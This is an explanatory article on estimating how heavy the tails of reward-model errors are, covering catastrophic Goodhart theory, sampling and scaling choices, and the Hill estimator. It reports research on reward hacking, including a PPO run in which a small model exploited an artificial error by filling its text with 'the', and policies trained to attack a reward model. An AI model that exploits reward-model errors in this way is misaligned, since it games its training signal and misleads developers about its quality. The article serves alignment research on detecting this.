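# Estimating how heavy the tails of reward model errors are from finite samples

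## What a heavy-tailed reward error is and why it matters

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number scoring how good the response is. Developers usually start from a language model, replace the layer that predicts the next word with a layer that has a single output, and train the result on preference data, which records which of two responses to the same prompt a judge preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model takes the place of human judges. A language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

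Skywork, a developer of open reward models, publishes example scores from an 8-billion-parameter model it trained on about 80,000 preference pairs. In the prompt, Jane has 12 apples, gives away 4, buys 1 more and splits what she has equally among herself and her two siblings. A response that reaches the right answer, 3 apples each, scores 13.6875. A response that leaves Jane out of the division and ends at 4 apples each scores −9.1875. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model gives the same two responses 0.5625 and −8.5. Both models rank the correct response higher, but a score means little outside the model that gave it, because training on comparisons teaches a model which response should score higher without fixing the zero point.

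Every reward model outputs a score, the proxy reward U, that differs from the true utility V it should track by some error X, so U = V + X. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) attributes this error to insufficient data, human biases and other factors. A response with a large positive X scores far above its true utility. We cannot observe X directly, because the model outputs only U.

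All three quantities vary from one response to the next, so their distributions depend on which policy generates the responses ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that chooses actions, in this case words). Here it is the base policy, the language model before optimization. Optimization moves the model away from the base policy, and the distance is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an optimized policy π and a base policy π₀, this is the sum, over all responses y, of π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)), in units called nats. It is zero when the two policies agree and large when π often produces responses that π₀ almost never produces. For example, the best-of-n method draws n responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves under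 a technical condition on the reward that this moves the policy by at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats, or about 3.6 nats for n = 100.

RLHF commonly maximizes the expected score minus a penalty, E[U] − β·KL, where β sets the penalty's strength. Developers hope that the reward model's errors stay small on responses like those the base policy already produces. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this penalty as the most common way to keep such a proxy accurate, and adds that it also limits how much the policy can learn. Developers therefore have reason to weaken the penalty, and to ask what errors that would allow.

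### Heavy and light tails

Much of the answer depends on the upper tail of the error X, meaning how quickly F̄(x), the probability that X exceeds x, falls as x increases. The tail is heavy if, for every t > 0, e^(tx)·F̄(x) grows without limit as x increases. In other words, the tail probability eventually stays above any decaying exponential, however slow the decay. The tail is light if some decaying exponential bounds it from above.

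The table compares four distributions by the chance that a draw lands more than a given number of standard deviations (SD) above the mean. The lognormal here is the exponential of a standard normal variable. The power law is a Pareto distribution with tail exponent α = 3, for which doubling x divides the probability of exceeding x by eight.

| Distribution | Tail | 2 SD | 3 SD | 5 SD | 10 SD | 20 SD |
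|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | light | 1 in 44 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 1.3 × 10^23 | 1 in 3.6 × 10^88 |
| Exponential | light | 1 in 20 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 1.3 billion |
| Lognormal | heavy | 1 in 27 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 170 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Power law | heavy | 1 in 34 | 1 in 69 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 6,700 |

The exponential distribution is light-tailed, but it has the most probability beyond 2 SD, and the power law has less than the lognormal. The power law overtakes the lognormal only somewhere between 5 and 10 SD. Heavy tails are defined by behavior far from the mean. Within a few standard deviations of the mean, where nearly all of any sample lies, a lighter-tailed distribution can have more probability beyond a given threshold than a heavier-tailed one. The lognormal row also shows that a tail can be heavy without following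 a power law, which matters later because the extreme-value shape ξ is zero for both the lognormal and the normal.

### What the tail decides

If the proxy reward has light enough tails under the base policy, the KL divergence from that policy limits how much the expected reward can rise. Mroueh considers a reward that is sub-Gaussian under the base policy, meaning roughly that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL divergence of D nats from the base policy can then raise the expected reward by at most σ√(2D), whichever training algorithm produced it. At 2 nats, the limit is 2σ.

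Kwa and colleagues show that if the error makes the proxy reward heavy-tailed under the base policy, with a finite mean, then limiting KL divergence from that policy doesn't limit the proxy reward. For any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy stays within the limit and has an average proxy reward above the target. If the true utility is light-tailed, the expected utility of these policies approaches a value no higher than the base policy's as the divergence shrinks to zero. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it.

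Their companion theorem covers the favourable case. It assumes that the error and the utility are independent and both light-tailed, that the utility has no upper bound, and that the score has a continuous distribution. Under those assumptions, the expected utility of the optimal policy rises without limit as the penalty weakens, with β falling towards zero.

A policy can copy the base policy almost all the time and, with a small probability, write a response with an enormous score. Its KL divergence from the base policy is then roughly that small probability times the logarithm of how much more often it writes such responses than the base policy does. With the power law from the table, a 1-in-100 chance of scoring above 1,000 raises the mean by at least 10 and gives a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. A 1-in-100,000 chance of scoring above a million also raises the mean by at least 10, but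 the divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. The policy can keep making these responses rarer and their scores larger, and the divergence shrinks each time. With an exponential tail of unit SD, both policies would have a divergence of about 10 nats, because the base policy's probability of such scores falls so fast that the logarithm grows as quickly as the frequency shrinks.

These theorems prove that certain policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing under a fixed penalty, in which case utility could grow too. A reader commenting on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog post with an earlier version of the argument, objected that training would have to sample some of the extreme responses to learn such a policy, and that rewards big enough to change the policy despite their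 rarity should be trivial to spot as outliers. The reply was that the main worry is future training methods, which would optimize better and may be too opaque for anyone to inspect the outliers. The objection is reasonable for RLHF as developers run it now, provided somebody looks at the logged rewards.

The favourable result for light-tailed error assumes that error is independent of utility, and Kwa and colleagues concede that real reward models seem to violate this assumption. They construct a case in which utility follows a standard normal distribution, while the error is normal with variance 4 for responses whose utility lies between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. Neither utility nor error is heavy-tailed, yet the highest scores come overwhelmingly from responses in that middle range, so selecting for ever higher scores leaves expected utility at 1 or below. Heavy-tailed error removes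 the protection that the KL penalty might have given, but this example shows that light-tailed error is not enough to guarantee it.

To demonstrate the failure, Kwa and colleagues trained Pythia 1B, a small open language model, with the standard algorithm PPO. They used one reward model's score as the true utility and added an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how many times the word "the" appeared. With a KL target of 0.5 and no clipping of rewards (clipping would have prevented the result), the model learned to fill its text with "the", and the proxy reward passed 10^9.

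A heavy-tailed error can make stronger selection reduce utility, even when the error is the smaller part of the score on ordinary responses. In a best-of-n simulation, Kwa and colleagues gave utility a standard deviation of 2 and most of their error distributions a standard deviation of 1, then kept the highest-scoring of up to 65,536 draws. With normal error, the winner's utility rose steadily with n. With lognormal error or Student-t error, which has a power-law tail, it rose at first but in five of six combinations began to fall once n reached roughly 100 or 1,000. A reward model's average error is therefore a poor guide to how the model behaves under strong selection.

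In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead made the tail heavy by raising the size of each training score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign, which stretches the extremes without changing any ranking. Under a KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept climbing, while the score from a stronger reward model not used in training rose and then collapsed. Under a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which is related to KL but penalizes large probability ratios more heavily, the second score typically rose and levelled off. The heavy tail was again artificial, and quality was measured by another reward model, so the runs demonstrate a mechanism but don't show how often it arises. They do suggest a practical use for tail estimates, which can help a developer choose between penalties.

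### Heavy tails in a bounded score

A language model has a finite vocabulary and a finite context window, the maximum length of text it can take in, so a reward model can receive only finitely many inputs. Its scores therefore have a maximum, above which the tail probability is exactly zero, which is below any exponential. Strictly speaking, then, no such reward model has heavy-tailed scores.

Mroueh nonetheless describes reward models as unbounded by construction. The final layer of a typical reward model is linear, so the design sets no upper limit on the score. A highest score still exists, but only because the number of possible inputs is finite. Kwa and colleagues put the number of possible token sequences (tokens are the word fragments a model reads) above 10^2000, which is far too many to search, so nobody knows what the highest score is.

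They therefore adopt a working definition: a distribution of reward or error is effectively heavy-tailed if it takes sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed law models it well over the range of values that occur. Both conditions matter. The low-divergence policy in the power-law example needed responses that score above 1,000, and if no response scored above 10, no policy could push the mean past 10, whatever shape the distribution had below that. "Sufficiently large" has no numerical threshold and probably can't have one, since it depends on how much false reward would do harm and how much divergence the developer allows. By this standard, Kwa and colleagues found the open reward models they examined consistent with light tails. For a real reward model, developers need to find out how the tail behaves over the scores an optimizer could reach.

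The first step is to choose the population, meaning which prompts to use, whose responses to score and which scale to use for the score, because each choice can change the tail. The second is to estimate how fast the tail probability falls, using the largest sampled scores. The third is a formal test, because an estimator returns a number even when the data are insufficient to distinguish a light tail from a heavy one. The last is to judge how far beyond the largest sampled score the result can be trusted.

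## Deciding what to sample and on which scale

A reward model's scores have a distribution, and so a tail, only once we specify how often each response occurs. Two analysts can therefore use the same reward model to score responses sampled in different ways and report different tails without either making a mistake.

Kwa and colleagues took two such samples for Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. One consisted of 30,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, with every token picked uniformly at random from the vocabulary. For the other, the small chat model Llama 7B-chat generated 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens at temperature 1, which leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. The scores of the Llama sample looked approximately normal. The random-token scores were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

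### Whose responses to score

The theorem about heavy-tailed rewards assumes a heavy tail under the base policy. A sample to test that assumption should come from that policy at temperature 1, with the prompts and length limit that training will use. Common generation settings, such as a lower temperature or a rule that discards unlikely tokens, suppress the rare responses that make up the tail. Even the Llama sample only approximates such a sample, because each sequence began with five random tokens instead of a user's request.

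Uniformly random tokens show how a reward model scores gibberish. The tail of those scores would matter directly if the base policy chose tokens uniformly at random. It doesn't, so Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the Llama sample. A very high score on gibberish shows that the reward model can produce such scores, but not how often a real language model would write that text. Ordinary scores on gibberish are also inconclusive, because a response that the reward model overrates may be fluent, and random sampling almost never produces fluent text.

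Samples from a partly optimized policy show which responses training can reach. Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to attack a Skywork reward model, which received raw token sequences without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the attacking policy's scores had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and a Rényi penalty made the tail less heavy. Zhang and colleagues also describe widely used open reward models as approximately light-tailed on prompts like those in the models' training data. Both can be true because the attack changed how often each response occurred.

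It is hard to infer the base policy's tail from an optimized policy's scores. A policy that has partly learned an exploit mixes ordinary responses with exploiting ones, and the mixture can look heavy-tailed whatever the shape of the base policy's scores. Optimization can also leave that shape unchanged. The exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective multiplies each response's base probability by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), and if the base scores are normal with standard deviation σ, this only raises their mean by σ²/β. A sample from the optimized policy is useful for monitoring a training run, but it bears on the theorem only if the developer restarts training with that policy as the new reference.

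### One prompt or many

An analyst can study the scores of a base policy's answers separately for each prompt or pool them across prompts. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, show 5,000 scores for each of two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem. The bulk of each distribution was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. Their theory allows the mean and spread of that curve to differ between partial answers. Such differences can completely change the tail of the pooled scores.

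Suppose the scores for each prompt are normal with mean zero, and the standard deviation σ varies across prompts so that 4/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. The pooled scores then follow a Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. Its upper tail is a power law with exponent α = 4, or shape ξ = 1/4, even though no single prompt has a heavy tail. Replacing 4 with ν in the construction gives a t distribution with ν degrees of freedom.

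| Score above | Prompt with median σ (1.09) | Prompt with σ = 5 | All prompts pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 430,000 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 270 |
| 10 | 1 in 4 × 10^19 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 3,600 |
| 20 | 1 in 4 × 10^74 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 54,000 |

About 0.7% of prompts in this example have a σ above 4, yet they account for 89% of the scores above 10. The heavy tail is a property of the whole population of prompts. In a fixed test set of 1,000 prompts, the largest σ would typically be about 7, so far enough out, the tail of the pooled scores would fall like that of a normal distribution with that σ.

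For RLHF, the tail for each prompt is the one that matters, because the policy chooses its responses but not its prompts. In their proof, Kwa and colleagues raise the probability of high-scoring sequences and write the result as a product of the policy's own token choices, so the proof applies to one prompt at a time. By Mroueh's bound, a policy that moves D nats on a prompt can gain at most σ√(2D) there. Averaged over prompts, the gain is at most √(2SD̄), where S is the mean of σ² and D̄ is the mean divergence. In the example S = 2, so a policy that moves 2 nats on average can gain at most 2.8 points, and this limit shrinks to zero as the divergence does. Catastrophic Goodhart therefore cannot occur, even though the pool is heavy-tailed. That protection would disappear if the spreads varied so much that S was infinite, as it is for a Student t with 2 or fewer degrees of freedom.

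The pooled tail instead describes how often an extreme score will turn up somewhere in a training run. It also matters when the optimizer can choose among prompts. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring prompt-and-response pairs in a whole dataset for further training is selecting from the pool, and in the example would mostly keep prompts with large spreads.

A light pooled tail is more informative than a heavy one. If any prompt that occurs with positive probability has a heavy tail, the pool must have one too, so a light pool means every such prompt has a light tail. But a prompt that supplies one response in 10,000 hardly affects a sample of ordinary size, so the sample may miss its heavy tail. A heavy pool could come from a single heavy-tailed prompt, from spreads that vary across prompts, or from prompt averages that are themselves heavy-tailed. Li and colleagues assume upper and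 lower limits on the spread, which rules out the Student t example, but they require only a finite second moment for the means, so their assumptions still permit a heavy pool.

Tails do seem to differ between real prompts. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated the tail separately for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt, and the estimates varied widely. Their parameter measures how densely scores cluster near the maximum after rescaling to between 0 and 1. A "heavy" tail in their sense means many responses score near the top, which is a different property from the one in Kwa and colleagues' theorems, so the two kinds of estimate shouldn't be compared. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) also distinguishes the tail for a single prompt from variation across a population of queries.

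### From the score's tail to the error's tail

Kwa and colleagues' favourable theorem concerns the error X, while sampling shows only the score U. If X and the true utility V are independent, the score's tail limits the error's tail. Pick any number c. Whenever V exceeds −c and X exceeds t + c, their sum U exceeds t, so independence gives

P(U > t) ≥ P(V > −c) · P(X > t + c).

If c is a fixed number for which P(V > −c) is at least one half, the tail of the score U is at least half as large as the tail of the error X shifted by c. A fixed shift and a fixed factor cannot turn a heavy tail into a light one, so if U is light-tailed, X is too. For example, when the median utility is zero and 1 response in 100,000 scores above 20, at most 1 in 50,000 has an error above 20. A heavy-tailed U doesn't show that X is heavy-tailed, because the heavy tail could come from the utility V.

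The argument fails when error and utility are dependent. Let the utility V follow a Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, let Z be an independent standard normal variable, and suppose the error is X = Z − V. The score V + X then equals Z, which is exactly normal, so no sample of scores, however large, would reveal the heavy tail in the error. About 1 response in 3,200 has an error above 10, while about 1 in 10^23 has a score above 10.

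Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a light-tailed score can hide a heavy-tailed error and utility, but call this unusual and don't expect it in practice. Whether they are right depends on one feature of the utility. Since X = U − V, an error above t requires either a score above t/2 or a utility below −t/2, so

P(X > t) ≤ P(U > t/2) + P(V < −t/2),

however X and V depend on each other. If the score has a light upper tail, the error can have a heavy one only if the utility has a heavy *lower* tail. In other words, some responses must be far worse than the rest, and the reward model must fail to register how bad they are.

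A bounded score with a heavy-tailed error doesn't seem so strange. In the same paper, Kwa and colleagues discuss a stock-trading agent whose true reward is profit, which is heavy-tailed, and whose training reward is profit clipped to a bounded interval. If the interval runs from −1 to 1, a loss of 1,000 scores −1, so the error is +999. This example counts against their remark that such cases are unusual, though they present it as a warning about transforming rewards and don't connect the two.

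Language models may behave similarly. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) found that lognormal and stretched-exponential distributions gave most of the best fits to the error severities of open-weight language models. Like the lognormal, a stretched exponential with an exponent below 1 is heavy-tailed. The severities are ratings, so they only roughly indicate actual harm.

Preference training could add to the problem. The usual training loss for a pair of responses is log(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the amount by which the preferred response outscores the other. At g = 5 the loss is below 0.007, so scoring a disastrous response far below a merely bad one barely lowers it further. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) points out that this objective captures only the relative order of responses and does not guarantee that the learned score is numerically close to the true one.

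The remark is therefore safe to rely on where utility has a floor, as it does for answers that are simply right or wrong, but doubtful where utility includes harms with no natural limit. Optimizing the score doesn't favor such harms, because they don't raise it, but the KL penalty would not prevent them either. If utility has a heavy lower tail under the base policy, some policies very close to the base policy have an arbitrarily low average utility that their scores barely reflect.

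### Measuring the error directly

A developer can avoid these inferences by estimating V separately and subtracting it from the score. Routine evaluation does not include such measurements. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) names ranking accuracy and mean squared error as standard metrics for a proxy reward, but both are averages and give little information about how the largest errors are distributed.

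The cheapest substitute for true utility is a better reward model, often called a gold scorer. Zhang and colleagues, in their experiments with artificially heavy tails, trained against a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model and used a 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model as the gold scorer. The larger model took too much compute to run routinely during training, so they applied it every 10 steps to 128 held-out prompts. That is enough to track an average, but estimating a tail requires thousands of responses scored by both models.

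The two models' scores must also be on the same scale before an analyst subtracts one from the other. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model scored the correct answer to the question about Jane's apples about 13 points higher than its 27-billion-parameter model did, but scored the wrong answer slightly lower. Subtracting the raw scores would make it look as if the smaller model had made a large error on the correct answer, even though it judged that answer correctly. An analyst can instead fit a straight line that predicts one model's score from the other's and study the residuals, but the result then depends on the choice of line.

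A gold scorer also makes errors, so if its score is V + E, subtraction gives X − E instead of X. Mistakes that both models make, perhaps because they learned from similar data, cancel in the residuals. Agreement between two reward models is therefore weak evidence that either is accurate in the tail. If the gold scorer occasionally gives a good response an extremely low score, the residual for that response shows a large positive error that the proxy never made.

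Human labels avoid some shared mistakes but cost much more. They are also usually on a bounded scale, such as 1 to 7. If V always lies between a and b, then P(X > t) lies between P(U > t + b) and P(U > t + a), however U and V depend on each other. The error's tail is therefore the score's tail shifted by a few points, so bounded labels cannot change whether we judge the tail to be heavy. They are still useful for checking whether the highest-scoring responses are any good.

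The tail of a reward model's errors can be measured most cleanly on problems with checkable answers. If every incorrect response has the same utility, then the scores of incorrect responses differ from their errors only by a constant, so both have the same tail. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) recommend plotting the logarithm of the fraction of incorrect responses above each score. The slope keeps steepening if the errors are normal, settles at a constant if they are exponential, and flattens towards zero if they are heavy-tailed. They prove that, for bounded utility and independent errors, an extremely high-scoring response is on average as good as possible if the errors are normal, somewhat better than a random response if they are exponential, and no better than a random response if they are heavy-tailed.

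Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) have the data for such a plot in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. They scored 10,000 responses to each problem with six open reward models, across 2,878 combinations of problem and language model, and separated correct from incorrect responses. Correct responses had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect responses often had larger variance. So the spread of the error seems to depend on utility, as it did in Kwa and colleagues' counterexample with light tails. Gui and colleagues prove that picking the highest-scoring response can then be worse than picking at random. If errors are normal and their spread is largest at some low level of utility, the highest-scoring response in a large enough sample will come from that level.

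These separated scores come close to an error distribution for real reward models. A brief search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that publishes the distribution of differences between an open reward model's scores and a gold standard for open-ended responses, but it could easily have missed some.

### Zero points, repeats and rounding

Preference training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which response a beats response b with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(U_a − U_b))). This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, U_a and U_b. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, and neither does adding a different constant for each prompt, as long as training compares only responses to the same prompt. A pooled distribution can therefore contain offsets between prompts that the training data never determined. Subtracting each prompt's median score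 before pooling removes these offsets. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* describes a similar freedom within a single prompt when its responses fall into two groups with no comparisons between them.

Adding a constant to all scores, or multiplying them by a positive constant, leaves the tail class and the shape ξ unchanged. Adding a constant changes the Hill estimate, however, because that estimate uses ratios of scores. A nonlinear transformation can change the tail class. Raising scores to a high power can make a light tail heavy, and mapping them into a bounded interval removes the tail, though a logit transform can sometimes undo this mapping.

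The scale to analyze is the one the optimizer receives. Some training algorithms standardize the scores for each prompt by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In a group of m responses, no standardized score can exceed √(m − 1), which is about 2.6 for a group of eight, so a heavy tail in the raw scores can't give the policy a huge reward. Best-of-n selection uses only the ranking, so any transformation that preserves the order leaves its choices unchanged, as Gui and colleagues point out. The relevant quantity for best-of-n is how utility changes among the top-ranked responses.

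Most tail estimators assume independent draws from a continuous distribution, and language model samples often violate both conditions. Responses to the same prompt share that prompt's mean and spread. A pooled sample of 30,000 scores from 100 prompts therefore includes only 100 independent draws of prompts, and a standard error that ignores this will be too small. Resampling whole prompts instead of single responses gives a more accurate one. For short answers, a model may also write the same text many times, and 50 copies of one response show the score function's value at only one point. Deleting the copies is unsafe because the theorems weight each response by how often the base policy writes it, so it is better to keep them and report how many distinct responses lie in the tail.

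Rounding creates further ties. Many reward models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two or three significant decimal digits. Between 8 and 16 its values are 0.0625 apart, so only 128 different scores are possible in that range, and between 16 and 32 the steps double to 0.125. (Skywork's 13.6875 and −9.1875 are both whole multiples of 0.0625.) The largest scores in a sample, which carry the information about the tail, get the coarsest rounding. Ten thousand responses may yield only a few distinct values at the top, with gaps that reflect the number format more than the reward model. Running the final layer in 32-bit arithmetic removes most of these ties, but converting saved scores to 32 bits doesn't, because it can't restore the lost digits.

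## Probability plots and the Hill estimator

The quickest way to inspect a tail is to sort the scores and plot them against the values that a reference distribution would typically produce. The largest of n scores has rank 1. On a normal probability plot, the score with rank i is the vertical coordinate of a point, and the horizontal coordinate is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability i/(n + 1). Normally distributed scores fall close to a straight line whose slope is their standard deviation. If the right-hand end of the plot rises above that line, the upper tail is heavier than a normal tail, and if it drops below, the tail is lighter. Some software swaps the axes, which reverses both readings.

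A tail can be heavier than a normal distribution's and still be light. Exponential scores, for example, also curve upwards on a normal plot, although their tail is light. To look for a heavy tail, we need to use the exponential distribution as the reference, because the definition uses it as the boundary between light and heavy tails.

On an exponential probability plot, the score with rank i goes at horizontal position log((n + 1)/i). Exponential scores form a straight line, lighter tails bend downwards, and heavier tails bend upwards. A tail is heavy exactly when the ratio of height to horizontal position eventually grows without limit. Gui and colleagues recommend the same plot, turned on its side, for incorrect responses. Analysts often plot only the upper part of the sample, since the shape of the lower part is irrelevant to the upper tail.

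A score 2.3 units further to the right on this plot is ten times rarer. For a standard normal distribution, the score exceeded by 1 response in 100 is 1.04 higher than the score exceeded by 1 in 10. The next two tenfold steps, to 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, add 0.76 and 0.63. The same three steps add 2.3 each for an exponential distribution with mean 1, and 6.6, 11.7 and 19.2 for the lognormal.

The last point or two on the right often fall far from the line, but they are weak evidence about the tail. In an exponential sample of any size, the gap between the largest and second-largest scores is exponential with a mean of one standard deviation, so the largest score exceeds the next by at least three standard deviations in 5% of samples. The largest of 15,000 exponential scores is between 8.3 and 13.3 times the mean in 95% of samples. Kwa and colleagues plotted the upper half of 30,000 scores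 in this way and rightly called a plot with one outlier ambiguous.

Several high points in a row are also weaker evidence than they look, because the sorted values are correlated. If the fifth-largest score is high, the four above it must be at least as high. One safeguard is to simulate a few hundred exponential samples of the same size, plot them all, and check whether the curve for the real data leaves the band they form.

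### From a straight line to an estimate

If we plot the logarithm of each score against the same horizontal positions, a power law gives a straight line whose slope is the shape ξ. Lognormal scores bend downwards on this plot, although their tail is also heavy. RDocumentation, an online manual for the statistical language R, describes the Hill estimator as the slope of a line fitted to the k highest points and forced through the next-highest point.

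Bruce Hill proposed the estimator in 1975, and it follows from maximum likelihood. Suppose that above some positive threshold u the scores Y follow an exact power law, so that

P(Y > y | Y > u) = (y/u)^(−1/ξ).

Define the log-excess of a score as E = log(Y/u). It exceeds t when Y exceeds u·e^t, which has probability e^(−t/ξ). The log-excesses are therefore exponential with mean ξ. Given k of them, the log-likelihood is

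−k log ξ − (E₁ + … + E_k)/ξ,

and setting its derivative to zero gives ξ = (E₁ + … + E_k)/k. The best estimate is simply the average log-excess. In practice the analyst uses the (k + 1)th largest score as the threshold. Writing Y₍ᵢ₎ for the ith largest score, the Hill estimate is

H(k) = (1/k) · Σ log(Y₍ᵢ₎ / Y₍ₖ₊₁₎), summed over i = 1 to k.

An exponential variable has a standard deviation equal to its mean, so the average of k independent log-excesses has a standard error of ξ/√k, which the analyst estimates by H/√k. *How to Make a Hill Plot* (Drees, de Haan and Resnick, 2000) points out that H is the exact maximum likelihood estimate only for a Pareto distribution. For tails that only approach a power law, H is an approximation whose quality depends on k.

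The next table works through the calculation for the eleven highest of 1,000 scores, with k = 10.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 11.7 | 10.8 | 10.4 | 10.1 | 9.8 | 9.6 | 9.4 | 9.3 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 8.9 |
| log(score/8.9) | 0.274 | 0.193 | 0.156 | 0.126 | 0.096 | 0.076 | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 0.011 | – |

The logarithms add up to 1.053, so H = 0.105, with a standard error of 0.105/√10 = 0.033. Taken at face value, this estimate implies a power law with tail exponent α = 1/0.105, or about 9.5.

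### The Hill plot

A small k makes the estimate noisy because it uses only a few scores. The relative standard error is 32% at k = 10, 10% at k = 100 and 3% at k = 1,000. A large k biases the estimate by including scores from the middle of the distribution, where the power law doesn't hold. The estimator is consistent only if k grows with the sample size n while k/n shrinks to zero, but this condition allows almost any k for a single sample.

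A Hill plot shows H(k) for every k. The curve fluctuates at small k because of noise and drifts at large k because of bias. *Extreme value analysis of actuarial risks* (2011) describes the hope that there is a stable range in between, where the noise is tolerable and the bias doesn't yet dominate. Analysts look for this plateau and take its height as the estimate of ξ. Hill advised increasing k until "it seems unwise to proceed", as quoted in *Inference about the tail of a distribution. Improvement on the Hill estimator* (2010).

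Drees and colleagues break the curve into three parts. For moderate k,

H(k) ≈ ξ + ξ·W(k)/k + b(n/k),

where W is a Brownian motion (a continuous random walk) and b is a bias that fades as k/n shrinks. The noise term is a running average, so successive estimates share most of their data. The curve can stay flat for a while by chance, or wander smoothly in one direction as if it were following a trend. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, call the choice of a stable region "notoriously difficult". They also criticize a rule that automates it by checking how many neighbouring estimates lie close together, because the rule ignores the correlation between them.

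In their 1997 textbook on extremes, Embrechts, Klüppelberg and Mikosch called badly misleading Hill plots "Hill horror plots". A tail probability of 1/(x log x) is enough to produce one. It differs from a pure power law with ξ = 1 only by a slowly changing factor, and its true ξ is also 1. But the Hill estimate would average about 0.70 on the top 10% of scores, 0.80 on the top 1%, 0.89 on the top 0.01% and still only 0.92 on the top millionth. An analyst who uses the top 1% of 100,000 scores would get a standard error of about 0.025, so the confidence interval would be narrow but would typically exclude the true value of 1.

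A plateau can also form at the wrong height. *Levy-stable distributions revisited* tested the estimator on simulated draws from a stable distribution, a type of heavy-tailed distribution, with α = 1.8. The estimates were close to the truth only for k below 50. The plateau lay between k = 200 and k = 400 and gave α of about 2.85. A power law has a finite variance only if α is above 2, so an analyst who trusted the plateau would wrongly conclude that the variance was finite. In *Threshold selection and trimming in extremes* (2019), data from a log-gamma distribution produced a curve that was stable up to k of about 500 but badly biased. A modified estimator designed to reduce bias followed the Hill curve over most of that range, so comparing the two would not have exposed the error. Student-t and Burr samples produced no real plateau, even though their distributions have power-law tails.

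Real data can show the same pattern. Belzile and Davison analyzed 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padova. The Hill estimates looked stable up to about 150 exceedances but were much higher than the estimates from a generalized Pareto fit to the same data. The true shape parameter for Padova's rainfall is unknown, but at least one of the two methods must be wrong.

Drees and colleagues recommend drawing a second version of the Hill plot with k on a logarithmic axis, which gives more space to the small values of k where the bias is lowest. They prove that for tails which only approach a power law, the curve stays near the true value over a larger share of this version's width than of the ordinary version's. For an exact Pareto distribution, the ordinary version is better. Since nobody knows beforehand which case applies, they advise drawing both.

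A better plot can't supply information that the sample lacks. In the same paper, Drees and colleagues simulated Student-t samples with 10 degrees of freedom, for which ξ = 0.1. With 1,000 draws, their automatic method of reading the plot had a root-mean-square error of 0.13. The best fixed k, which an analyst could find only by knowing the true distribution, still gave an error of roughly 0.1, as large as ξ itself. Their theory implies that in large samples from this distribution the error shrinks like n^(−1/7), so halving it takes about 128 times as many draws. This matters because a developer would want to distinguish a mild power law like this one from a light tail.

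Some analysts who score responses to many prompts will prefer to choose k by a fixed rule rather than read hundreds of plots. Hsu and colleagues set k to the square root of the number of responses, which favours low bias over low variance. With 1,024 responses, this gives k = 32 and a relative standard error of about 18%. They warn that the estimate can be very noisy with fewer than 50 responses.

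The standard error H/√k measures only the noise and assumes independent draws. Resampling whole prompts accounts for scores that cluster by prompt, but it does not correct the bias. *Extreme value analysis of actuarial risks* notes that the standard bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, does not capture the Hill estimator's bias properly.

### Why a positive estimate is not evidence of a power law

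Each log-excess is the logarithm of a ratio that is at least 1, so the Hill estimate is positive for any sample unless the top k + 1 scores are all tied. The eleven scores in the worked example are typical of the highest values among 1,000 draws from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 3. They come from a light tail with ξ = 0, so the estimated α of about 9.5 doesn't describe a real power law.

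The standard error of the Hill estimate H is H/√k, so the estimate always lies exactly √k standard errors above zero. That is 3.2 standard errors with k = 10 and 10 with k = 100, whether the data are normal, uniform or Pareto. Dividing the estimate by its standard error therefore cannot test whether ξ is zero.

The table below gives the value that the Hill estimate approaches as the sample grows, using a fixed top fraction of the scores. The normal distribution has mean zero and standard deviation 1, and the exponential starts at zero. The last column gives the true shape.

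| Distribution | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% | Top 0.01% | True ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0 |
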